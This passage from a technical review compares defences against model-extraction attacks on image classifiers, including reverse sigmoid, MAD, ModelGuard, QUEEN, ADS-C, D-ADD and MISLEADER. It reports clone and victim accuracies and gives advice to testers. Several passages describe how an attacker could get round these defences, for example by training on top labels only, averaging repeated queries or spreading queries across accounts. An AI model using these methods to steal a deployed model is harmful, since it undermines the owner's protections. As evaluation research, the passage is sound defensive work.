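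Adaptive Misinformation also exceeded the distortion limit, and it lowered the victim's accuracy on Caltech256 from 85.67% to 84.16%. Tang and colleagues include both defences for comparison, but where either one kept clone accuracy low, it reduced the victim's utility by more than the limits allow.

Measured distortion also depends on which images are used. Tang and colleagues measured distortion on the attacker's queries and measured the victim's accuracy on its normal test set. If a defence applies the same cap on distortion to every answer, that cap holds for honest users too. Adaptive Misinformation, however, concentrates its changes on unfamiliar images, so its distortion on the attacker's queries probably overstates the harm to ordinary customers. A tester should measure distortion on both the attacker's queries and the normal test set.

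A distortion limit of 1.0 is hard to interpret without knowing how it affects what customers do with the probabilities. Tang and colleagues tested one use, telling familiar images from unfamiliar ones by the size of the top probability. They measured the chance that a random familiar image scores higher than a random unfamiliar one, so guessing gives 0.5. With ModelGuard-S, this chance stayed at 0.8 or above for distortion limits up to 0.75, and in most cases at 0.7 or above until the limit reached 1.5. With hard labels only, it was always 0.5, because every top probability is then 1.

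Customers with other uses may tolerate more or less distortion, so Tang and colleagues repeated their main tests with limits from 0.25 to 2.0. Testers can do the same, as long as they fix the limit for the main result before the first defended run.

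## Testing against an attacker who trains on the probabilities

After recording the undefended results and setting a distortion limit, the tester can switch the defence on, send the same queries again and train a clone on the probabilities it returns. Most published claims for defences that alter probabilities rest on this direct-query test. How much a defence harms the clone depends largely on where it puts the probability it takes from the top class, which the tester can work out from the defence's formula before training any clone.

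### Reverse sigmoid

Lee and colleagues started from a clone that already matches the victim and looked for the change to the answers that would raise its cross-entropy most. In the extreme case, the defence takes as much as it can from the top class and gives it to unlikely ones. That would make all confident answers look alike, so they chose a milder rule that still depends on the true probability. It uses the sigmoid function, s(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and its inverse, s⁻¹. For each true probability y_k, the defence computes

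y_k − β·[s(γ·s⁻¹(y_k)) − ½]

and rescales the results to add up to 1. Before rescaling, this lowers probabilities above one half and raises those below. β sets the size of the change, and γ sets how quickly it grows as y_k moves away from one half.

On Caltech256, Tang and colleagues used β = 0.008 and γ = 0.2. If the victim is completely certain of its answer, the top class loses 0.004 and each of the other 255 classes gains 0.004. After rescaling, the top class has 0.49 and the others have about 0.002 each. The absolute changes add up to 1.01, which is also the largest distortion they measured for this defence. Half of the probability has moved, but it is spread over 255 classes, so the top class still leads by a wide margin. For an untrained clone, the training signal points the same way as the one from the unaltered probabilities and is about half as long.

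Less certain answers change even less. Setting β = 2/3 would change a completely certain three-class answer by 1.0, but it changes the answer (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) only to (0.54, 0.30, 0.16). This changes the direction of an untrained clone's training signal by less than 2 degrees.

The defence mostly destroys the differences between unlikely classes. At the Caltech256 setting, a probability of one in a thousand becomes 0.0034 before rescaling, and one in a million becomes 0.0035. A clone can no longer learn that the first class was a thousand times more plausible than the second.

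Reverse sigmoid looked much stronger in the original tests. Lee and colleagues found that when the attacker made 19,200 queries, it cut the clone's agreement with the victim from 82% to 40% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 2% on CIFAR-100. They set no distortion limit and searched for the mildest setting that reduced the clone's accuracy by at least 20%. On CIFAR-10, the chosen setting also changed the top class for 15% of test images, although the victim's accuracy fell only from 75% to 73%. Reverse sigmoid therefore preserves labels only if β is small enough, and a tester should check whether it does at the exact setting under test.

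### Prediction poisoning (MAD)

MAD, the defence that Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz proposed in *Prediction Poisoning*, works on the clone's parameters instead of the probabilities alone. The name stands for "maximizing angular deviation". In the notation used earlier, an answer y moves the clone's parameters in the direction yᵀG, where each row of G is the direction that most raises the log-probability of one class. As Tang and colleagues give the formula, MAD returns the answer ŷ that maximises

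‖ ŷᵀG/‖ŷᵀG‖ − yᵀG/‖yᵀG‖ ‖²

within the limits on distortion and the top class. Dividing by the lengths leaves two arrows of length 1. The squared distance between them is 2 − 2cos θ, where θ is the angle between them, so a larger distance means a larger angle.

G depends on the attacker's clone, which the defender can't see, so MAD computes G from a stand-in network with random weights. An answer that turns the stand-in's training step by 90 degrees may turn the real clone's step by much less, especially if the attacker starts from a pretrained network, as in the ModelGuard tests.

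MAD is also slow, because it solves a separate optimisation problem for each query. On CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues measured 30.8 seconds for 1,000 queries, compared with 1.3 seconds without a defence and 1.6 with reverse sigmoid.

### ModelGuard-W

ModelGuard-W needs no stand-in clone. Tang and colleagues wanted to maximise the cross-entropy between the true answer y and the returned answer ŷ, which means minimising Σ y_k log ŷ_k. The logarithm of the unknown ŷ makes this hard to solve, so they swapped the two answers and minimised

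Σ ŷ_k log y_k

instead. The defender knows every log y_k, so this is a weighted sum of the unknown probabilities. The constraints are linear too: the distortion must stay within the limit, the top class must stay on top, and the probabilities must be non-negative and add up to 1. A problem of this kind is called a linear programme, and standard software can find its exact optimum.

For (0.60, 0.30, 0.10), the weights are −0.51, −1.20 and −2.30. Moving probability to class 3 lowers the sum most, so the programme does this until class 3 is level with class 1 or the distortion reaches its limit. With a limit of 1.0, it returns (0.50, 0, 0.50), a tie that the software has to break in favour of class 1.

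Under the same limit, ModelGuard-W changes a nearly certain answer on Caltech256 to about 0.5 for the top class and 0.5 for the class to which the victim model gave the lowest probability. Reverse sigmoid moves the same amount of probability, and so gets the same distortion score, but divides it among 255 classes. A clone that learns the reverse sigmoid answer gives the right class 0.49 and each wrong class 0.002, while one that learns the ModelGuard-W answer gives almost equal probability to the right class and one wrong class.

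### Results at the same distortion limit

The table shows the clone accuracy that Tang and colleagues measured in the direct-query attack with natural images. Reverse sigmoid, MAD and both versions of ModelGuard were set to a maximum distortion of about 1.0.

| Defence | Caltech256 | CUB200 | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.00% | 71.28% | 65.96% | 87.32% |
| Rounding | 79.53% | 63.27% | 63.59% | 86.91% |
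| Reverse sigmoid | 76.92% | 57.71% | 62.80% | 84.86% |
| Adaptive Misinformation | 76.22% | 52.09% | 63.45% | 82.84% |
| ModelGuard-S | 71.72% | 52.97% | 57.52% | 84.11% |
| MAD | 66.20% | 49.90% | 59.37% | 83.61% |
| ModelGuard-W | 56.02% | 32.14% | 53.09% | 75.06% |
| *Label-only floor* | *72.47%* | *49.10%* | *55.54%* | *83.51%* |

ModelGuard-W reduced clone accuracy the most on all four victim models. Tang and colleagues attribute this to solving the linear programme exactly, and describe the earlier defences as heuristic. But the solution is optimal only for the simplified objective, which does not guarantee the lowest clone accuracy. The evidence that ModelGuard-W achieves this is experimental. When they varied the distortion limit, ModelGuard-W usually remained the strongest defence, and MAD and reverse sigmoid came close only near the maximum of 2.0.

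Reverse sigmoid aims to make the probabilities less useful than the labels, but it did not do so on any of the four victims. The clone trained on the altered probabilities still scored above the label-only floor each time. With MAD, the clone scored below the floor only on Caltech256. On CIFAR-10 it scored 0.10 points above the floor, a difference too small to tell which was better.

Chen and colleagues repeated several of these tests with their own victims. On Caltech256 they measured 77.24% for reverse sigmoid, 67.21% for MAD and 53.37% for ModelGuard-W, all within three points of the original results. But on CUB200 their clone of the undefended victim reached 80.79%, compared with 71.28% in the table, although both studies used the same type of network and drew queries from the same collection. It would therefore be unsafe to compare defences across the two studies on that dataset.

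Most of these defences look stronger when the attacker uses synthetic queries, because misleading answers also make the attacker's next images worse. On Caltech256 with synthetic queries, MAD reduced the accuracy of the direct-query attacker's clone from 63.16% to 8.48%, a drop of 54.68 points, and ModelGuard-W reduced it to 4.88%. When the same attacker used natural images, MAD reduced the clone's accuracy by 16.80 points.

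### QUEEN

QUEEN treats queries differently depending on its estimate of how much of each class the user has already explored. This assumes that an attacker covers the classes more broadly than an ordinary customer does.

Before the service opens, the defender runs the training images through the victim model and collects the features the model computes just before classification. A small network maps these features to points on a plane, with images of the same class close together. For each class, the defender records the centre of the points and their average distance from it, d. The circle of radius d around the centre is the sensitive region. Chen and colleagues found that models trained on central images of handwritten digits were more accurate than models trained on outlying ones, so they treat central queries as more valuable to an attacker.

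Each new query is then also a point on the plane. If it lies at a distance a from the centre of its predicted class, its sensitivity is

½ erfc((a − d)/d),

where erfc is a standard function that falls smoothly from 2 to 0. The sensitivity is 0.92 at the centre and 0.5 at the edge of the region. QUEEN draws a small circle around each recorded query, larger for more sensitive ones, and adds up the circles' areas as a share of the sensitive region. In the main tests, Chen and colleagues set the threshold for this share at 0.2. QUEEN's response depends on where the query falls:

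- **Outside the sensitive region:** QUEEN shifts the image's features towards the most distant class and stops just before the top class would change. It returns the probabilities for the shifted features.
- **Inside the region, close to an earlier query:** QUEEN returns the true answer, since the attacker learns little that is new.
- **Inside the region, in a new place, with the threshold not yet reached:** QUEEN returns the true answer and records the query.
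- **Inside the region, in a new place, with the threshold exceeded:** QUEEN tries to reverse the clone's training signal.

The reversal uses the formula introduced earlier, 2q′ − y, adjusted where necessary to give valid probabilities. Here q′ is the average prediction of randomly selected small stand-in clones, each trained on a separate part of the training data.

The real clone, with prediction q, then receives the signal 2q′ − y − q. This is the exact opposite of the honest signal, y − q, only if q′ = q. Suppose the true answer y is (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) and the stand-ins' prediction q′ is (0.50, 0.30, 0.20). QUEEN returns 2q′ − y, which is (0.40, 0.30, 0.30). A clone that makes the same prediction as the stand-ins gets (−0.10, 0, 0.10), the exact opposite of the honest signal. But an untrained clone that gives each class a probability of 1/3 gets (0.07, −0.03, −0.03), which is only 23 degrees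 away from the honest signal and still pushes the clone towards the right class. Chen and colleagues' proof covers the case where the stand-ins match the clone.

The direct-query results are nevertheless the most extreme of any defence here:

| Victim | Clone, no defence | Clone, QUEEN | Victim accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech256 | 83.57% | 0.39% | 86.84%, 83.16% |
| CUB200 | 80.79% | 0.5% | 82.42%, 80.71% |
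| CIFAR-100 | 66.74% | 1.0% | 76.12%, 74.23% |
| CIFAR-10 | 87.42% | 10.00% | 92.74%, 90.01% |

Every clone under QUEEN scored exactly what random guessing would give. This is suspicious because a misled clone should make its own particular errors and score somewhat above or below chance. A clone that gives every image the same label, however, scores exactly 10% on CIFAR-10 and 1% on CIFAR-100, because each test set contains equally many images of each class. Most likely, training collapsed and the clones stopped distinguishing between images.

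It is also unclear why the collapse was so complete. When Chen and colleagues varied the threshold on CIFAR-10, QUEEN reversed at most about a tenth of the answers, and the rest kept their top class by design.

An attacker would notice a clone that gives every input the same label, and might fix it by lowering the learning rate or leaving out the strangest answers. A tester who sees accuracy exactly at chance should look at the clone's predictions, then try other training settings before attributing the whole drop in accuracy to the defence. A clone trained on just the labels from the same answers still reached 81.17% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

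QUEEN also keeps a separate count for each user, so an attacker with many accounts would reach the threshold later. Chen and colleagues say the owner can link accounts by their IP addresses, but they don't examine this in their direct-query test.

### The penalty in ADS-C

ADS-C also relies on a stand-in clone, but Ullah and Khojasteh use it to check whether learning to favour a given class on a given image would make a clone worse on other images.

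The defender trains the stand-in and measures how far its answers are from the victim's on a set of held-out images. The gradient of this error, g, is the direction in which a change to the parameters increases the error fastest. The defender then makes two copies of the stand-in, moving one a small step ε along g and the other the same step against it. The first copy is slightly worse than the original and the second slightly better. For each query, the penalty on class k is

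Δ_k = [log p_k(worse copy) − log p_k(better copy)] / 2ε.

When Δ_k is positive, the worse copy gives class k the higher probability, so training a clone towards k on this image should move it towards the worse copy. The service multiplies each true probability by exp(λΔ_k), where λ is the strength of the defence, and rescales the results to add up to 1. The copies are fixed, so each query needs only two extra passes through a small network.

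The penalty mostly affects unlikely classes. For 98% of the CIFAR-100 images, the class with the largest boost was outside the victim's top five.

### Why the unbudgeted version hurt the victim more

Ullah and Khojasteh first applied the penalty at the same strength to every image. On CIFAR-100, a strength of 0.5 lowered the victim's accuracy by 12.2 points and the clone's by only 5.9. On CIFAR-10, the victim's accuracy fell by 11.3 points and the clone's by 9.6. Because the victim lost more accuracy than the clone on both datasets, an owner would have done better to deploy a less accurate model.

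The penalty does not adjust for how close the victim's decision was. On a tenth of the CIFAR-100 images, the top class was at most about twice as probable as the runner-up, while on half of them it was more than 240 times as probable. The size of the push was almost unrelated to this lead (correlation 0.12). At strength 0.5, the largest push on a typical image multiplied a rival's probability, relative to the top class, by about 6,000. Many confident answers survived because the rival's probability started near zero, but the top class changed on 26.1% of images, beginning with the closest decisions.

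These changes harm the victim more than the clone. Suppose the penalty turns (0.41, 0.39, 0.20) into (0.39, 0.41, 0.20). If class 1 was correct, the victim now gives a wrong answer, but only two of the probabilities the clone trains on have changed, each by 0.02. Close decisions also seem to contain little that a clone needs, so corrupting them further does little to stop it.

Ullah and Khojasteh repeated the test without the label changes, which let them separate the two effects. The clone lost 5.9 points on CIFAR-100. Altering the probabilities without changing the top class caused 2.8 points of that loss and caused no loss for the victim. Changing the labels caused the other 3.1 points and the victim's entire loss of 12.2 points.

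A defender can predict this loss of accuracy without training a clone. The victim's probabilities and the penalties determine the strength at which each image's top class changes. The victim's loss of accuracy at strength λ is roughly the share of correctly classified images whose top class changes at or below λ. For CIFAR-100 at strength 1, the predicted loss was 34.9 points and the measured loss was 33.3.

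### The per-input budget

ADS-C fixes the problem by choosing a separate strength for each image. For every rival class j, let gap_j be the log-probability of the top class minus that of the rival, and let c_j be the rival's penalty minus the top class's. A strength of λ shrinks the gap by λc_j. The largest safe strength is therefore the smallest value of

(gap_j − m) / c_j

over all rivals that are gaining on the top class, where m is a small reserve, set at 0.05. ADS-C uses this value or the requested strength, whichever is lower. If the gap is already smaller than m, it leaves the answer alone.

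For the answer (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) with penalties of 0, 1 and 4, the log-probability gaps between class 1 and the other two classes are 0.69 and 1.79, so the largest safe strengths are 0.64 for class 2 and 0.44 for class 3. At a requested strength of 0.5, the unbudgeted version returns (0.33, 0.27, 0.40), which makes class 3 the top class. ADS-C lowers the strength to 0.44 and returns (0.37, 0.28, 0.35), which keeps class 1 on top.

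Most images have plenty of room. With a requested strength of 0.5, the average strength after the budget was 0.44 on CIFAR-100 and 0.47 on CIFAR-10. Since stronger settings no longer cost the victim accuracy, Ullah and Khojasteh could raise the strength to 3:

| Victim | Clone, no defence | Clone, strength 1 | Clone, strength 3 | Victim's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 47.34% | 37.16% | 29.95% | 0 |
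| CIFAR-10 | 81.44% | 64.74% | 51.80% | 0 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 47.84% | 45.19% | 34.51% | 0 |

To do the same damage, the unbudgeted version would have lowered the victims' accuracy by 27.5, 32.9 and 22.2 points. The clones' fidelity fell along with their accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the clone's agreement with the victim dropped from 83% to 52%.

Another test supports the explanation about close decisions. On CIFAR-100, Ullah and Khojasteh removed the budget for the images with the smallest leads. The victim lost 6.0 points, but the clone fell only from 29.95% to 29.15%. When they removed it for randomly chosen images instead, the victim lost about as much, but the clone fell to 25.9%.

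The zero in the last column refers only to top labels. Customers who use the probabilities still receive distorted ones. On CIFAR-100, the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and returned answers was 0.8 to 0.9 at the recommended setting. For an answer with a top probability of 1, a divergence of 0.85 means the defence cut that probability to about 0.43. The 0.8 to 0.9 range describes an average, whereas the ModelGuard limit applies to each answer, so the two studies don't show which defence does more damage for the same distortion.

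The test also favoured the defence somewhat, because the stand-in always had the same architecture as the attacker's clone, and the defender trained it on images from the same set that the attacker sent as queries. A tester should also try a clone with a different architecture and images from another collection, because the penalty may then point in a less harmful direction.

### How much a low score is worth

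Any attacker can run a direct-query attack, so the strongest attacker can do at least as well. A high score from this attack is therefore enough to show that a defence is weak. Against reverse sigmoid on Caltech256, for example, the strongest attacker can reach at least 76.92% accuracy.

A low score for the clone is weak evidence that a defence works, because the attacker can discard the probabilities and train on the labels alone. On Caltech256, doing so reduces the drop in the clone's score under ModelGuard-W from 26.98 points to 10.53. With ADS-C on CIFAR-10, the score appears to drop by 29.64 points, but labels alone produced a clone as good as the undefended one, so the probabilities gave the attacker no advantage for the defence to remove.

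An attacker can easily switch from training on the probabilities to training on the top labels. The stored answers already contain those labels, so the attacker needs a second training run but no new queries. The attacker could then label a few hundred images by hand and test both clones on them to see which is better. A gap of 16 points would be obvious. The returned answers may also reveal the defence, since an ordinary classifier rarely divides its confidence equally between unrelated classes such as dog and teapot.

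The direct-query test is still worth running. It checks that the defence works as designed, shows how the damage grows with distortion, and measures the protection against attackers who train on whatever they receive without checking it. Comparing its result with a label-only result also shows whether the defence has made the probabilities less useful than the labels. The test can't show how much protection remains once the attacker adapts by switching to labels or trying to recover the true probabilities.

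## Testing against an attacker who keeps only the top label

An attacker who keeps only the top label discards everything that a label-preserving defence changes. The tester should confirm that the defence doesn't affect this attacker's clone, then measure what the owner would gain by returning some wrong labels. Apart from refusing queries, returning wrong labels is the only way to make this attacker's training data worse, but honest users may receive some of them too.

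### Confirming that the clone stays the same

On Caltech256, Tang and colleagues report a label-only clone accuracy of 72.47% without a defence and exactly the same accuracy under rounding, reverse sigmoid, MAD and both versions of ModelGuard. The scores on the other three victim models don't change under these defences either, with natural or synthetic queries. Separate training runs rarely agree to a hundredth of a point, so the researchers probably reused one clone's score or fixed every random choice. Identical scores are expected if unchanged labels produce an unchanged clone, but these results don't independently test that argument.

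*MISLEADER* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) provides a better test, because its scores vary from one defence to the next, as scores from separate runs would. The attackers were data-free, meaning they had no real images of the victim's classes and made their queries with a generator network. One attacker trained on probabilities and the other on labels. The table shows clone accuracy on CIFAR-10 under three defences with a distortion limit of 1.0.

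| Defence | Clone trained on probabilities | Clone trained on labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.36% | 84.67% |
| Random noise | 84.28% | 84.02% |
| MAD | 78.06% | 84.06% |
| Gradient redirection (Mazeika and colleagues) | 79.33% | 84.28% |

The two attackers used different methods and numbers of queries, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful. The label-trained clones differ by at most 0.65 points, while repeated runs of the same test varied by about two points. The defences lowered the victim's accuracy by up to 0.93 points, so they must have changed a few labels, but too few to affect the clone noticeably.

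Ullah and Khojasteh compared the labels directly and found that ADS-C changed none of them, even at high strengths. Their label-only clone reached 47.01% on CIFAR-100, with a standard deviation of 0.64 points over three runs. Without the standard deviation, a reader could mistake a half-point difference for an effect of the defence.

QUEEN does change some labels, but the label-only clone in Chen and colleagues' test still reached 81.17% on CIFAR-10.

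The smoothing attack, which averages the answers to several versions of each image, raised the accuracy an attacker can get from labels alone on the other three victims as well as on Caltech256. When the service returned only hard labels, the attack reached 53.33% on CUB200, 61.19% on CIFAR-100 and 86.16% on CIFAR-10, 2.65 to 5.65 points above the plain attack. A label-preserving defence also doesn't change the labels of the cropped and flipped versions, so an attacker facing ModelGuard-W could get the same results by reducing each answer to its label before averaging. Tang and colleagues averaged the altered probabilities instead, and their clone reached only 52.47% on CIFAR-100 under ModelGuard-W, so a tester should run the version that averages labels.

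### False answers to unfamiliar images

Adaptive Misinformation, by Kariyappa and Qureshi, is the only exception in the ModelGuard results. The victim model is trained with outlier images so that it gives unfamiliar inputs a low top probability. When a query's top probability falls below a cut-off, the service returns a wrong answer from a second network. Tang and colleagues used cut-offs from 0.25 on Caltech256 to 0.7 on CIFAR-10, to avoid a large drop in the victim's accuracy.

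The table shows the results for natural images. The last column divides the clone's loss by the victim's. A value of 1 would mean that the owner could do as well by deploying a worse model.

| Victim | Label-only clone, before and after | Victim's loss | Clone's loss per point of victim loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB200 | 49.10%, 27.27% | 0.97 points | 22.5 |
| Caltech256 | 72.47%, 67.20% | 1.51 points | 3.5 |
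| CIFAR-100 | 55.54%, 52.84% | 0.81 points | 3.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 83.51%, 80.30% | 1.28 points | 2.5 |

CUB200 stands out, probably because of the images the attacker sent. The victim model classifies only birds, while the attacker sent random ImageNet images, most of which show something else. The service could therefore give false answers to many of the attacker's queries while rarely misleading customers who sent photographs of birds. Caltech256 contains everyday objects, many of which also appear in ImageNet, so fewer of the attacker's images were unlike the victim's training images.

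The drop to 27.27% also overstates the protection, because this attacker would do better to keep the probabilities. Under the same defence, the direct-query clone reached 52.09% on CUB200, and it also beat the label-only clone on the other three victims. This is probably because many false answers spread their probability over several classes. Training on such an answer pushes the clone only weakly towards any one class, whereas reducing it to a hard label makes it look confident. A recovery attack did better still, undoing the defence almost completely. When a defence changes labels, the tester can no longer assume that the label-only attack is the attacker's safest choice.

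The ratios in the table also vary between studies. When Chen and colleagues tested the same defence on CIFAR-10, the victim lost more accuracy than the label-only clone did. A single published ratio is therefore a poor guide to how the defence will perform on another victim.

Results for clones trained on probabilities show how much the defence depends on unfamiliar queries. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *D-ADD*, list three cases:

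- For a classifier of 17 kinds of flower, the attacker sent photographs of indoor scenes. Adaptive Misinformation cut clone accuracy from 82.35% to 27.2%.
- For CIFAR-10, the attacker sent images from CIFAR-100, a closely related collection. Accuracy fell from 87.11% to 77.2%.
- For CIFAR-100, the attacker sent images from CIFAR-10. Accuracy rose slightly, from 49.31% to 51.0%.

Cheng and colleagues argue that defences can no longer rely on an attacker's queries being unfamiliar, because owners now train large models on broad public data and attackers can collect similar data. A defence that looks for unfamiliar images won't flag queries that match the training data, as they do in Ullah and Khojasteh's tests. A tester should therefore include at least one attacker who uses such queries.

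### Judging the account instead of the image

A single image is weak evidence of whether an account belongs to an attacker, since honest customers sometimes send odd photographs and attackers sometimes send ordinary ones. D-ADD, the defence by Mei and colleagues, assesses the last 16 or 32 queries from an account together. If they differ too much from the training data, the service answers the account's current query with a random label.

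The comparison uses the features that the victim computes just before classification. For each class, the defender stores the mean μ_r and the covariance matrix Σ_r of the training images' features. The defender then groups an account's recent queries by predicted class and computes the same quantities, μ_a and Σ_a, for each group. The distance between the two is

‖μ_r − μ_a‖² + tr[Σ_r + Σ_a − 2(Σ_r Σ_a)^½],

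where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With a single feature, this is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. If the training images have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and an account's queries have mean 0 and standard deviation 3, the distance is 4. The account looks suspicious even though its average image is perfectly normal. The account's score is the average distance over the predicted classes, weighted by the number of queries in each.

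Honest customers' images may come from different cameras or have different backgrounds from the training data, so D-ADD first moves each query's features part of the way towards the centres of the classes to which the victim model assigns high probability.

Looking at several queries together makes detection much more accurate. Mei and colleagues set each detector to accept 95% of honest queries to the CIFAR-10 victim. A detector that used only each image's top probability accepted 34.46% of the attacker's CIFAR-100 images, while D-ADD's detector, which looks at several queries together, accepted 0.03%. When the honest queries came from STL-10, a different photo collection with nearly the same classes, the two detectors accepted 57.80% and 5.69% of the attacker's images.

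In their test of the complete defence, a data-free attacker trained clones on labels alone:

| Victim | Clone, no defence | Clone, D-ADD | Victim's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.95% | 12.72% | 0.28 points |
| CIFAR-10 | 89.01% | 10.24% | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 68.71% | 2.85% | 0.37 points |
| Flowers-17 | 67.05% | 5.61% | 0 |

These clones do about as well as guessing, as expected. A random label has no connection with the image, so a flagged attacker learns nothing from it, even by repeating the query. For natural images, the study tested only clones trained on probabilities, and D-ADD cut their accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 87.11% to 12.42%. A label-only clone should do about as badly, because flagged queries get random answers in either case.

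The table gives the victim's loss on standard test images, which closely resemble the training data. (The study's text puts the largest loss below 0.1%, which doesn't match its own figures.) The loss could be much higher for an honest customer with unusual photographs, because D-ADD might flag most of that customer's queries. A tester should therefore simulate whole accounts of honest but unusual users and report the accuracy each account receives.

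Mei and colleagues also tested D-ADD against an attacker who hides unfamiliar images among genuine ones. With 5,000 genuine CIFAR-10 images mixed evenly into the queries, clone accuracy was 89.44% without the defence and 27.46% with it. They count this as a success because a clone trained on the 5,000 genuine images alone reached 70.48%, so adding the unfamiliar images hurt the attacker. But an attacker who notices this can send only the genuine images, which look like ordinary use. The defence then lowers clone accuracy by about 19 points, rather than 62.

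### Random wrong labels

An owner who can't tell attackers from customers could give everyone a few wrong labels. Suppose the victim model is right 95% of the time and the service replaces a random 10% of its answers with other classes. Users then get the right answer about 86% of the time. The clone's accuracy should fall by much less than those roughly nine points, because correct labels on similar images usually outnumber the scattered wrong ones.

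Experiments on undefended models also support this. Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025), in *Attackers Can Do Better*, found that clones reproduce a victim's correct answers much more reliably than its natural errors. False labels scattered by a defence should be at least as hard to learn, because they follow no pattern.

*On Stealing Graph Neural Network Models* (Podhajski, Dubiński and colleagues, 2025) tested random label flips. Graph neural networks classify the nodes of a graph, such as products linked by joint purchases, using each node's own data and its connections. The attacker could make only 100 queries and received only labels, so it grouped similar nodes and queried one representative of each group. In the clone, a network with random, untrained weights computed features for a small classifier, which was trained on the returned labels.

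The defence flipped each label with a probability of 10%. The study doesn't measure how much accuracy users lost as a result, so the loss in the last column is an estimate, calculated as 10% of the victim's accuracy.

| Dataset | Clone, no flips | Clone, 10% flips | Clone's loss | Users' estimated loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 82.5% | 79.1% | 3.4 points | 9.5 points |
| CS | 78.4% | 77.9% | 0.5 points | 9.4 points |
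| Physics | 91.2% | 90.0% | 1.2 points | 9.6 points |
| Photo | 86.8% | 82.5% | 4.3 points | 9.3 points |
| WikiCS | 65.5% | 62.7% | 2.8 points | 7.3 points |

On every dataset, users would lose more than twice as much accuracy as this clone, and on CS almost twenty times as much.

Weaker attackers lost more accuracy. When Podhajski and colleagues trained the whole clone on the 100 answers, instead of only the small classifier, its accuracy on Reddit fell from 47.0% to 28.6%. Even the better attack lost 9.8 points on Pubmed, a network of medical papers, where the attacker had only ten queries. One wrong label in ten is hard to offset when each class has only three or four examples. Random flips therefore work best against attackers who have few answers or use them badly, and a test with such an attacker would make the defence look better than it is.

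Testers should measure fidelity against the victim's original answers, before the defence flips any. On Physics, the clone's accuracy fell by 1.2 points, but its reported fidelity fell from 92.7% to 84.1%. Most of that drop probably comes from comparing the clone with the defended victim, since even a perfect copy of the undefended victim would disagree with a tenth of the defended victim's answers.

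If the service flips an image's label, it must also return the same wrong label every time it receives that image. If it instead decides at random on each query whether to flip the label, an attacker can submit the image three times and take the majority answer. With a 10% chance of a flip on each query, two or more of the three answers would be wrong in only 2.8% of cases.

### Wrong labels that follow a pattern

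A clone can learn false labels that are consistent from one image to the next. Ullah and Khojasteh tested this in a relaxed version of ADS-C, which normally uses a separate budget for each image to keep its top class unchanged. The relaxed version enforces the budget on only 90% of images, chosen at random but fixed in advance. The other 10% receive the full penalty, which changes most of their labels. The penalty determines the new class, so the errors are less arbitrary than random flips.

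The owner can work out the loss of accuracy beforehand. At strength 3, applying the full penalty to every image would lower the victim's accuracy on CIFAR-100 by 64.0 points. Applying it to a tenth of the images should lower it by a tenth as much, 6.4 points, which matches the measured loss.

| Version, at strength 3 | Victim's loss | Clone trained on probabilities | Clone trained on labels |
|---|---|---|---|
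| CIFAR-100, budget on all images | 0 | 29.95% | 47.01% |
| CIFAR-100, budget on 90% | 6.4 points | 25.9% | 38.5% |
| CIFAR-10, budget on all images | 0 | 51.80% | 81.55% |
| CIFAR-10, budget on 90% | 7.9 points | 45.8% | 73.1% |

The relaxed version hurts the label-only clone, but not much more than it hurts the victim. For each point the victim lost, the clone lost about 1.35 points on CIFAR-100 and about 1.07 on CIFAR-10. When the service relaxed the budget further by enforcing it on only 30% of images, the clone lost less than the victim did, with 0.81 points per victim point on CIFAR-100 and 0.97 on CIFAR-10.

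Testing with only the direct-query attacker would make the defence look much better. The owner would have had to give up 32.8 points of victim accuracy, instead of 6.4, to reduce that attacker's clone to 25.9% accuracy without any budget, so the relaxed version looks about five times as efficient. But an attacker who knows about the defence would use only the top labels and get a clone with 38.5% accuracy.

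According to Ullah and Khojasteh, the damage occurs because the clone learns these systematic errors instead of averaging them away. This would explain why the trade-off is better than with random flips on the graph models. However, the two studies differ in so many other ways, including data type and number of queries, that the comparison is only suggestive.

They also tried changing only the labels that were closest to changing anyway. Every image received at least a small penalty, which lowered the victim's accuracy on CIFAR-100 by 0.30 points at the lower of two settings. The label-only clones scored 46.7% and 47.3% at the two settings, compared with 47.01% without the change. Changing only the closest decisions does little harm to users, partly because some of the changes correct the victim's mistakes. But it changed at most 0.2% of labels, too few to affect the clone.

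### Replacing the victim with a model that is harder to copy

In MISLEADER, by Cheng and colleagues, the owner keeps the original victim private and serves a replacement trained to agree with it on ordinary images while being hard to copy. Training alternates between two steps. First, a simulated attacker learns to imitate the replacement's probabilities on cropped, rotated and recoloured training images. Then the replacement learns to match the original victim on ordinary images and to differ from the simulated attacker on the altered ones. The owner trains three replacements with different architectures and returns the average of their probabilities.

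The service answers from a new model whose labels can differ from the original's, so the label-only floor measured on the original no longer applies. Honest users lose no accuracy. The replacement scored 95.46% on CIFAR-10, compared with 94.91% for the original, because averaging several models tends to cancel some of their individual errors.

The table shows accuracy for clones with the ResNet18 architecture under the two data-free attacks.

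| Victim | Attacker trains on | No defence | MISLEADER | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Probabilities | 87.36% | 40.70% | 46.66 points |
| CIFAR-10 | Labels | 84.67% | 71.04% | 13.63 points |
| CIFAR-100 | Probabilities | 58.72% | 15.28% | 43.44 points |
| CIFAR-100 | Labels | 72.57% | 55.82% | 16.75 points |

The label-trained clone on CIFAR-10 keeps 84% of its undefended accuracy. An attacker who can choose between the two attacks would train on labels, so the probability-trained clone's drop to 40.70% is a poor measure of the protection that remains. The training procedure probably explains much of the difference, because the replacement model learns to resist a simulated attacker that copies probabilities. The replacement must still give the right class on ordinary images, and those labels are what a label-only attacker copies.

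On CIFAR-100, MISLEADER's label-only result isn't the best in the study either. Two earlier defences held the ResNet18 clone to lower accuracy, at 52.98% and 55.38%. MISLEADER did better than both when the clone used either of two other architectures, but an attacker can choose ResNet18, which gave the most accurate clone.

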